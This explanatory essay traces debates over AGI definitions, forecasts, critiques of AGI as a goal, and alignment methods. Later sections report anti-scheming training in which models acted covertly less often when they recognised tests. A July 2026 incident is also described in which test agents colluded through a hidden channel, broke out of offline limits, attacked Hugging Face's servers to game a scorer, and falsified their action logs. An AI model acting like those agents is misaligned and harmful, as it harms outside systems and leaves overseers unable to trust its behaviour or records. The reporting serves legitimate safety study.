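Their main critics object to the equal weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) called the result a "flat checklist". A system that scores 90 percent on speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it can't remember anything from one day to the next. Reynolds doubted that anyone would call such a system generally intelligent. He also objected to testing each system only once.

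Hendrycks and colleagues had partly conceded this. They noted that a system could score a total of 90 with a zero for memory storage, and that its "amnesia" would severely limit it. They recommended publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

The problem comes from adding the scores, which lets one ability make up for another. Taking the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores as fractions and takes the tenth root, would instead let a single zero cancel all the other scores. GPT-5 would score 0 because of its zero for storing memories, and so would GPT-4, although GPT-5 is clearly better. A sensible measure probably lies between these, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes one alternative. How much memory is worth compared with mathematics depends on what one wants an AGI for, so no calculation can settle it.

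Tests designed for people may also not mean the same thing when a machine takes them. A person who does well on a few mental tests will probably do well on others, and psychologists built their idea of general intelligence on this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) noted that AI researchers had debated general intelligence largely without using that work. Hendrycks and colleagues did use it, but their table shows why it is risky to infer a machine's other abilities from a few scores. It includes a machine with full marks in mathematics and a zero for memory, a combination that would be unusual in a person.

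### Forecasts, and claims that AGI has arrived

Forecasts of AGI vary partly because forecasters mean different things by it. Grace and colleagues repeated their survey of AI researchers in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The pooled forecast was a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The corresponding date for the automation of every occupation was 2116, and the gap between the two dates was nearly as large as in the first survey.

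The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expected much faster change. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander, the critic of openly shared AI, helped to write. In the scenario, a leading company has AI that programs better than its best engineers by early 2027. The company uses this AI to speed up its research and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. *AI 2027* described one possibility in detail, not an exact prediction of events.

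In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to automate its own research, with an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an AI that carries out research on its own by March 2028, as Mesazhi's *Më 2026 presim që AI të bëjë zbulime të vogla* reported. He admitted that OpenAI might fail. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, but it based the claim on its own measurements, and people still set the research priorities.

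| Source | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's scenario | AI beats the best programmers, then becomes superintelligent | During 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | AI carries out AI research on its own | March 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

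Some people think AGI has more or less arrived. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning brilliant at some things and poor at others. The phrase "jagged AGI" fits the evidence well, but a system this uneven is not fully "general" in the normal sense.

On 2 November 2026, Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists, "and now it's mostly smarter than them", according to The National. He added that OpenAI had used 10,000 AI agents, running for about four days, to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. The newspaper could not immediately verify the claim about the problem.

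Several senior OpenAI staff had made a false claim of this kind in October 2025. They announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems in mathematics, but it had found existing solutions in old papers, and they deleted their posts. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* reported that Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, was more careful by January. Asked about groundbreaking discoveries, he said, "I don't think models are there yet." The mathematician Terence Tao had by then confirmed that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved one open problem "more or less autonomously", but he warned that many problems of that type had never received serious attention.

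That explanation doesn't work for the Millennium Prize claim, because mathematicians have worked on those problems for decades. OpenAI says its system solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof is right, it is very strong evidence against the view that AI only repeats what people have already found. However, a mathematician accused OpenAI of unfairly using his research, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. OpenAI also published hundreds of other results, and mathematicians complained that it was treating them as a free checking service. The proofs seem technically correct, but they are so hard to follow that a full check may take years.

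Altman offered no specific evidence for his broader claim about scientists, and he was preparing to sell shares in OpenAI to the public. Proving theorems is only part of science. Scientists also choose which questions to ask, run experiments, and explain their results to others, and the mathematicians found OpenAI's system lacking at explanation. A month later, at a conference in Las Vegas, Altman predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

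OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target without having built AGI, which its Charter defines as AI that outperforms people at most paid work. The date of AGI may therefore matter less than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that AI able to do all AI research without people could arrive before AGI and might lead to superintelligence. Anyone who waits for AGI before worrying about control could start too late.

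## 2021–2026: the objection that AGI is the wrong goal

Some critics argue that AGI is a bad goal even if it could be built soon, because nobody can say precisely what would count as achieving it, and because more limited systems might bring most of the benefits at less risk.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) set out this case in the most detail in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. The 16 researchers, some of them at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, described six "traps" that lead a field to choose its goals badly. AI research already had all six, but the researchers think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

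People who use the same word tend to assume that they want the same thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "illusion of consensus", and quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who wrote that AI researchers hope to build AGI but "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". They think open disagreement can be useful. Arguments about what privacy means, for example, help the concept keep up with new technology. But hiding the disagreement about AGI is harmful, because then nobody discusses which goal is worth having.

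Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that a vague goal is "supercharging bad science". In one of their examples, researchers built a model that could connect objects in a picture with the wider scene, and called this evidence of "imagination" without showing that it had much to do with human imagination. They also complain that AI researchers confuse exploring with testing. A proper test starts with a hypothesis and a result that would refute it, but it is hard to think of a result that would refute the hypothesis that a model is a step towards AGI.

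"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. Their example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Because the weight depends only on complexity, nursing a patient counts no more than a pointless game of the same complexity, and someone still has to decide whether that kind of intelligence is worth building.

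In a "goal lottery", luck or money decides which goal a field adopts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's Charter as an example, because it measures AGI by economic value alone and so gives no credit for raising one's own children. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise treats AGI largely as a commercial story, in which AI companies offer today's chatbots as proof that much bigger advances are close. High scores on popular tests also bring researchers money and reputation, even when the scores are a poor guide to real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that Chollet's ARC puzzles would avoid this problem, and Astra's success on the latest version didn't settle whether it was an AGI.

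"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. A developer who calls a system general can put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including doing many tasks, handling unfamiliar data and surprising people. Most papers that rely on the word don't define it.

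The last trap, "normalized exclusion", concerns who chooses the goal. The paper mentions image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a problem it says the companies still hadn't fixed more than eight years after it came to light. More varied teams might have caught it before release. The paper also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft privately defined AGI in terms of profit, although OpenAI had said the goal was for all of humanity.

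### Three recommendations, and a defence of vague goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals specifically enough for others to judge whether they are worthwhile. They also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many methods and spread its computing power among them. Finally, they want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data.

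An obvious reply is to define AGI better rather than abandon it as a goal. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in 2023, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps. But they think people like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, and that this conflicts with having many visions. If the field must have a single goal, they would make it "the support and benefit of human beings".

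That goal is at least as vague as AGI. The critics can answer that researchers have established ways to test whether a product helps patients or students, but those methods work on particular products, and an AGI developer could use them too.

Defenders of AGI can also point out that vague aims have often guided good research. DeepMind's founders wanted to build general AI, and their company produced AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, along the way. OpenAI's goal didn't commit it to a method, so it could switch from self-play to language models when those worked better. However, the Transformer, on which those language models depend, came from Google researchers who were trying to improve machine translation. OpenAI then saw how far the idea could go, which is a fairly good argument for having both specific and vague goals.

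Events since 2025 support the critics' claim that the term "AGI" is unclear. Systems have met standards that once sounded like AGI, yet people still disagree about whether it has arrived. But AI has also improved quickly at real freelance projects, which counts against the stronger claim that a confused goal holds back engineering.

### A system without a specification

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR in 2021, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more practical objection. Engineers normally specify what a product is for and the conditions in which it should work, then test it in those conditions. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise the objection, nobody can do this for a system advertised as able to learn and act "in any environment". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* adds that the builders don't agree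 on what they are building.

AlphaFold shows what a specification makes possible. Its input is a protein's amino acid sequence, and its output is the positions of the protein's atoms. In 2020, the organisers of a contest tested it on protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median accuracy score was 92.4 out of 100, roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. A biologist knows what that score means and which proteins it applies to.

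Those conditions matter because engineers need them to design representative tests. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without failing, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, because a system that failed more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). But this holds only if the tests resemble the way people will use the system. For a machine that anyone can use for anything, nobody knows what a representative set of tests would be.

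The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes two general systems that failed in this way. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it. Google seems never to have tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures before release. A narrow purpose makes good testing possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the paper also describes a narrow tool that failed. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already found.

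Defenders of general systems can reply that people are general too, and a medical board tests a doctor only on whether she can practise medicine. Similarly, a hospital could test a general model on reading X-rays and use it only for that. This answers much of the objection when the model does only the job it was tested for. It works less well for an agent that can use a computer freely, because the agent may do things that no one thought to test.

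People can also check some results without understanding the system that produced them. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude had since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a simple program check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis. But if the claim holds up, a narrow system will have made a general system's creative work trustworthy. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming can be checked this way.

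In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) writes that the two concluded that developers should build systems with a clear scope.

### The ideas behind AGI

Gebru and Torres also made a historical argument, independent of the one about testing. They asked why so many rich and talented people want AGI, and traced the desire to a family of movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The older movements look forward to people using technology to overcome their biological limits and spread through space. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

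Gebru's institute, DAIR, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the values behind much of the drive for AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The link is transhumanism, a word popularised in 1957 by the biologist Julian Huxley, who was also a leader of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think AGI's supporters have kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence and their hope of a perfected humanity.

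There is good evidence that some of these movements influenced OpenAI's founders. Altman recommended Bostrom's book before he proposed the laboratory, and Bostrom had co-founded an international association of transhumanists in 1998. The claim about eugenics is much weaker. McCarthy and Minsky were seeking general machine intelligence in 1955, before most of the seven movements existed, and curiosity about the mind is enough to explain why. The movements also disagree about AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central figure among the rationalists, is one of its fiercest opponents. Even if the history were entirely right, it wouldn't show that AGI is a bad goal, because people can pursue a good goal for bad reasons. The history does give outsiders a reason to look closely when AGI's builders say what "humanity" wants.

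### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They doubt that reaching AGI would matter as much as its builders or its opponents believe. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They later explained in their newsletter of the same name that they didn't mean AI's effects would be small or predictable.

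Their argument separates four stages:

1. Invention: researchers find a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the method into products.
3. Adoption: a person or firm decides to use a product and learns how.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through society, and organisations, habits and laws change to fit.

Invention can be very fast, but most of a technology's benefits and harms arrive in the later stages, which are slow. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they had much effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because mistakes on the road can kill people.

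Narayanan and Kapoor accept Sutton's "bitter lesson" about methods but deny that it applies to products. A social media feed runs on general learning methods, but its makers still write about a million lines of code around them. They also note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

They add that if economic value defines AGI, it will keep getting harder to reach. Suppose that AI takes over tasks worth $60 of every $100 that people now earn, and the price of those tasks falls by nine tenths. If nobody buys more of them, they are now worth $6, while the work that only people can do is still worth $40. The AI's share of the work, measured by value, has fallen from 60 percent to 13 percent, although it is just as capable. The numbers are invented, but the problem applies to OpenAI's Charter, which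 doesn't say whether "most economically valuable work" means work as people valued it in 2018 or on the day of the test.

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis detector, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long delay in self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently AI learned rather than a permanent limit.

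Their most important point is that a laboratory that builds an AI able to speed up AI research can use it immediately, without needing customers, new factories or a regulator's approval. If that AI then produces a far more capable system, experience with electricity may be a poor guide.

Narayanan has moved some way towards this. In 2025 he and Kapoor held that their argument for slow effects would apply "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". By July 2026 he was more careful, defending the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He still thought that nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

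So far no such break is visible from outside. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an essay for August 2026 on two attempts to have AI agents do open-ended AI research. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very little evidence, and the models keep improving. The claim that AI will diffuse slowly has held up better. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers are far from normal, agreed that American growth and unemployment looked much as they would if AI were an ordinary technology.

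### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor advise making society better at withstanding harm. They call this resilience, and contrast it with "nonproliferation", which means limiting who has powerful AI. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar defences to help against a misaligned AI. They regard a catastrophe from misalignment as speculative, since its true probability might be zero.

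Thompson objected that AI creates dangers that even its developers don't foresee, and thought these could justify government limits on what companies release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They argued that restrictions would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can guard, but AI has no equivalent.

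Much of this is persuasive whatever one thinks of AGI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI's help. But resilience depends on governments doing a lot of unglamorous work, and in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor found no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps supported. That has begun to change. Mowshowitz reported in November that the United States now had a national policy on DNA screening.

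The two camps do conflict over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them, cautiously, because it prevents a few companies from controlling AI and gives defenders good tools. They admit that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. That seems difficult, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

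### Tools in place of agents

Other critics want very powerful AI but not AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger lies in combining all three at a high level. AlphaFold is very good at predicting protein structures, but it has no other use and doesn't act on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre thinks people could get most of what they want from AI, such as new medicines, from systems that lack at least one of the three properties.

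Eric Drexler had made a related case in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arguing that even very rapid AI progress doesn't require AGI agents. Developers could automate research with many separate services, such as one that designs networks and another that tests them, with no single system pursuing goals of its own.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a design of this kind with colleagues in February 2025 and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. His "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Researchers could use it to plan experiments, and companies could use it to guard against harm by their agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious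 harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high.

The limit would have to be extremely low. If agents took a billion actions a day and the limit allowed each a one-in-a-million chance of harm, as many as 1,000 harmful actions a day might get through. The guard would have to estimate tiny probabilities accurately, even for kinds of harm that nobody had seen before.

A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can prompt a question-answering system for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. Customers have good reason to want this, because an agent that finishes a job saves them more work than a tool that gives advice. Since 2025 the leading companies have competed over agents rather than the tools Bengio and Aguirre propose, though that doesn't show those designs would fail.

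The record on specialised systems is mixed. In July 2024 DeepMind used two programs built for mathematics to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of six, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. A company that had bet on specialised mathematics programs would have fallen behind in a year. But predicting protein structures still suits a specialised program like AlphaFold, because it depends much more on molecular data than on written language. A general model can run such a program when a task requires it.

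Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the idea that AI has to develop towards replacing people. They think some automation is good, but that researchers put too much effort into automating everything and too little into systems that make teams of people more capable. They attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to the culture of computer science, and think both can change.

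AGI's defenders answer that rivals will build general agents whatever any one laboratory decides. This is a serious point for OpenAI, since a company that sold only narrow tools would probably lose customers and staff to those that sold agents. It is a poor excuse for universities and public funders, who don't have to compete with those companies and could pay for the work they neglect. Aguirre doesn't expect companies to hold back on their own either, so he argues for tools and also calls on governments to limit all developers at once.

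## 2022–2026: whether the systems do what their makers intend

OpenAI kept building general agents, so it needed a way to make them do what people intend. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described its plan in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI would first train models on human feedback. It would then train models to help people judge work that is too long or difficult to judge unaided. Eventually, AI would do much of the research on aligning stronger AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI would release its systems in steps and learn from each before building the next.

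Under this plan, each generation of models only had to behave well enough to help align the next, so nobody had to work out in advance how to align an AGI.

### Training on human preferences

GPT-3 predicted text, which is not the same as following instructions. If a user told it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests, because such lists are common in written text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in four steps:

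1. Contractors wrote good answers to a large set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model then wrote between four and nine answers to each of many new prompts, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a score.
4. The team used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers earned higher scores.

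In the third step, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person prefers A. With a three-point lead, the chance is 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the contractors' choices as well as possible. Each ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons, so a few dozen contractors could supply enough data.

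In the fourth step, the model learns to produce answers for which the following quantity is high on average:

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is its score. π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step, and β is a number the developers choose. The second term is a penalty for drifting. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses 0.46 points. Without the penalty, the model might drift towards odd text that scores highly but that no person would like.

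The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. The last step of training took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of what it took to train GPT-3. Because good behaviour took so little extra computing and customers wanted it, this was the most encouraging result OpenAI had yet had on alignment.

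InstructGPT still invented facts and would follow harmful instructions. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so it is unclear whose intentions the model had learned. A deeper problem is that the method rewards answers people approve of. If nobody can find the flaw in a 10,000-line program, it earns the same score as a correct one, and the model may learn to write programs that merely look right.

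### Releasing in steps

Altman argued for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people and governments would have time to understand the technology and adapt. Developers would also learn from real use what they could not work out in theory. OpenAI hoped that releasing weaker systems first would minimise situations in which it had only "one shot to get it right". Altman accepted that the risks of releasing a system might one day outweigh the benefits, and said OpenAI would then change its plans.

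*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that staff trying out a model trained to work on long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

The main objection is that small failures may give no warning of a large one. Bostrom had argued that a badly aligned system has a reason to behave well while it is weak. Even if a system isn't hiding anything, fixing the failures that tests detect may leave others in place. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous habits and OpenAI's tests can detect 90 of them. After OpenAI trains those 90 away, the model passes every test but still has the other ten.

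Iterative deployment also concerns released systems, but a sufficiently capable model can do harm while its makers are still training and testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in the same month.

### Superalignment

In July 2023, Sutskever and Leike set up a team at OpenAI to work on what OpenAI called "the machine learning challenges of aligning superintelligent AI systems with human intent". They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, using 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and run many copies of it.

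Human feedback would not be enough for a superintelligence, because people could not tell whether its work was good. The team could not experiment on a superintelligence either, so it studied a similar problem with existing models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a weak model supervise a strong one:

1. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on a task with correct answers.
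2. The small model labelled new examples, making many mistakes.
3. They trained GPT-4 on those flawed labels.
4. They compared it with another copy of GPT-4 that they had trained on the correct answers.

If the strong model merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the small model. They measured how much better it did with this ratio:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

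If the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the student gets 84 and a copy of the student trained on correct answers gets 90, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80 percent of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 as the student recovered close to 80 percent when the team added a training method that favored its own confident answers over its supervisor's. It already had much of the knowledge the tasks required, and the flawed labels were enough to indicate what the team wanted.

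The method worked much less well when the team trained reward models for ChatGPT, the task most relevant to OpenAI's plan. There the strong model typically recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment might overstate how well the method would work on a superintelligence. A superintelligence may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so learn to repeat them, whereas GPT-4 was less likely to copy the mistakes of a small model. GPT-4 had also read many examples of people doing the test tasks, while a superintelligence would have no human-written examples of superhuman work to learn from.

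The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent. The departures count against the founders' expectation that a laboratory with the right motives would protect safety work when it competed with products for resources, though they don't show that the research was misguided.

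Leike moved to Anthropic, which has pursued automating alignment research. In August 2026 it reported on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that run alignment experiments themselves. This supports the last part of OpenAI's plan, at least where a computer can score the results. An agent can try hundreds of ways to train a model if each attempt produces a number, such as the share of the gap recovered, but judging whether that number measures the right thing is harder to automate.

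### Training models not to deceive

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach "may apply to AGI"* describes its three stages. A model first learns to be helpful, then studies written safety rules, and then practises applying them through reinforcement learning. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the method "may apply to AGI and beyond", but users soon got the new models to break their rules.

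In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, tried the method on a more worrying problem, covert actions such as hiding relevant information from a user or deliberately doing badly on a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against such behaviour and then tested them in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

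That is about a thirtyfold improvement, and it carried over to new situations, as the developers of an AGI would need it to. However, if the rates held in ordinary use, a company with a million agents at work each day would still have thousands of covert actions.

The rates may not hold in ordinary use, because models can often recognize tests. After the training, the models mentioned being tested more often in their reasoning. Schoen and colleagues then altered the reasoning and found that a model acted covertly less often when its reasoning identified the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month, also sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it.

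If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, researchers cannot tell from improved test results alone whether its training has improved or it has become better at recognising tests. They can make tests more realistic, but more capable models may notice smaller clues.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym on several models. Each agent received a piece of software with a particular weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Their instructions said they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

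Some of the tasks had no solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents could not break 30 to 40 percent of the target programs through the intended weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

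On 8 July, agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also gained access to the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

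Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators concluded that most of them already had a way to get the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

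Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another hesitated, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, another rejected the idea as a form of manipulation.

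At least a fifth of the agents considered tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but false entries can also mislead the people who read the records.

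### Causes and missed warnings

OpenAI attributed much of the incident to reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward without doing what its developers wanted. Its example was a boat-racing program from a decade earlier that kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI said the agents also contributed to the incident by persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and readily adopting one another's goals.

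OpenAI had switched off many of its usual protections to measure what the models could do. When it later ran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI said that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it had improved those monitors with hindsight, so this result may overstate how well they would detect a different incident.

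The incident counts against the argument that small failures will not warn of larger ones, because several warnings preceded it. Agents first left messages for each other in May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed such activity late that month. At the start of July, agents overloaded the shared service and took it down. OpenAI's security staff repaired it but did not know about the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Iterative deployment requires a developer to notice small failures, understand them and stop in time, and OpenAI had trouble with all three.

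Outsiders know less about the incident than they might expect from the length of the reports. OpenAI chose the dates and questions for the METR investigation, could remove confidential information from the report and did not let the investigators run the research model. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators could not ask how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. One argued that such an investigation should not be called independent. METR had already addressed part of this concern by publishing the terms and stating that it took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

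According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites that summer. One group of agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agencies said they had found no loss of private data or damage to their systems.

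### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

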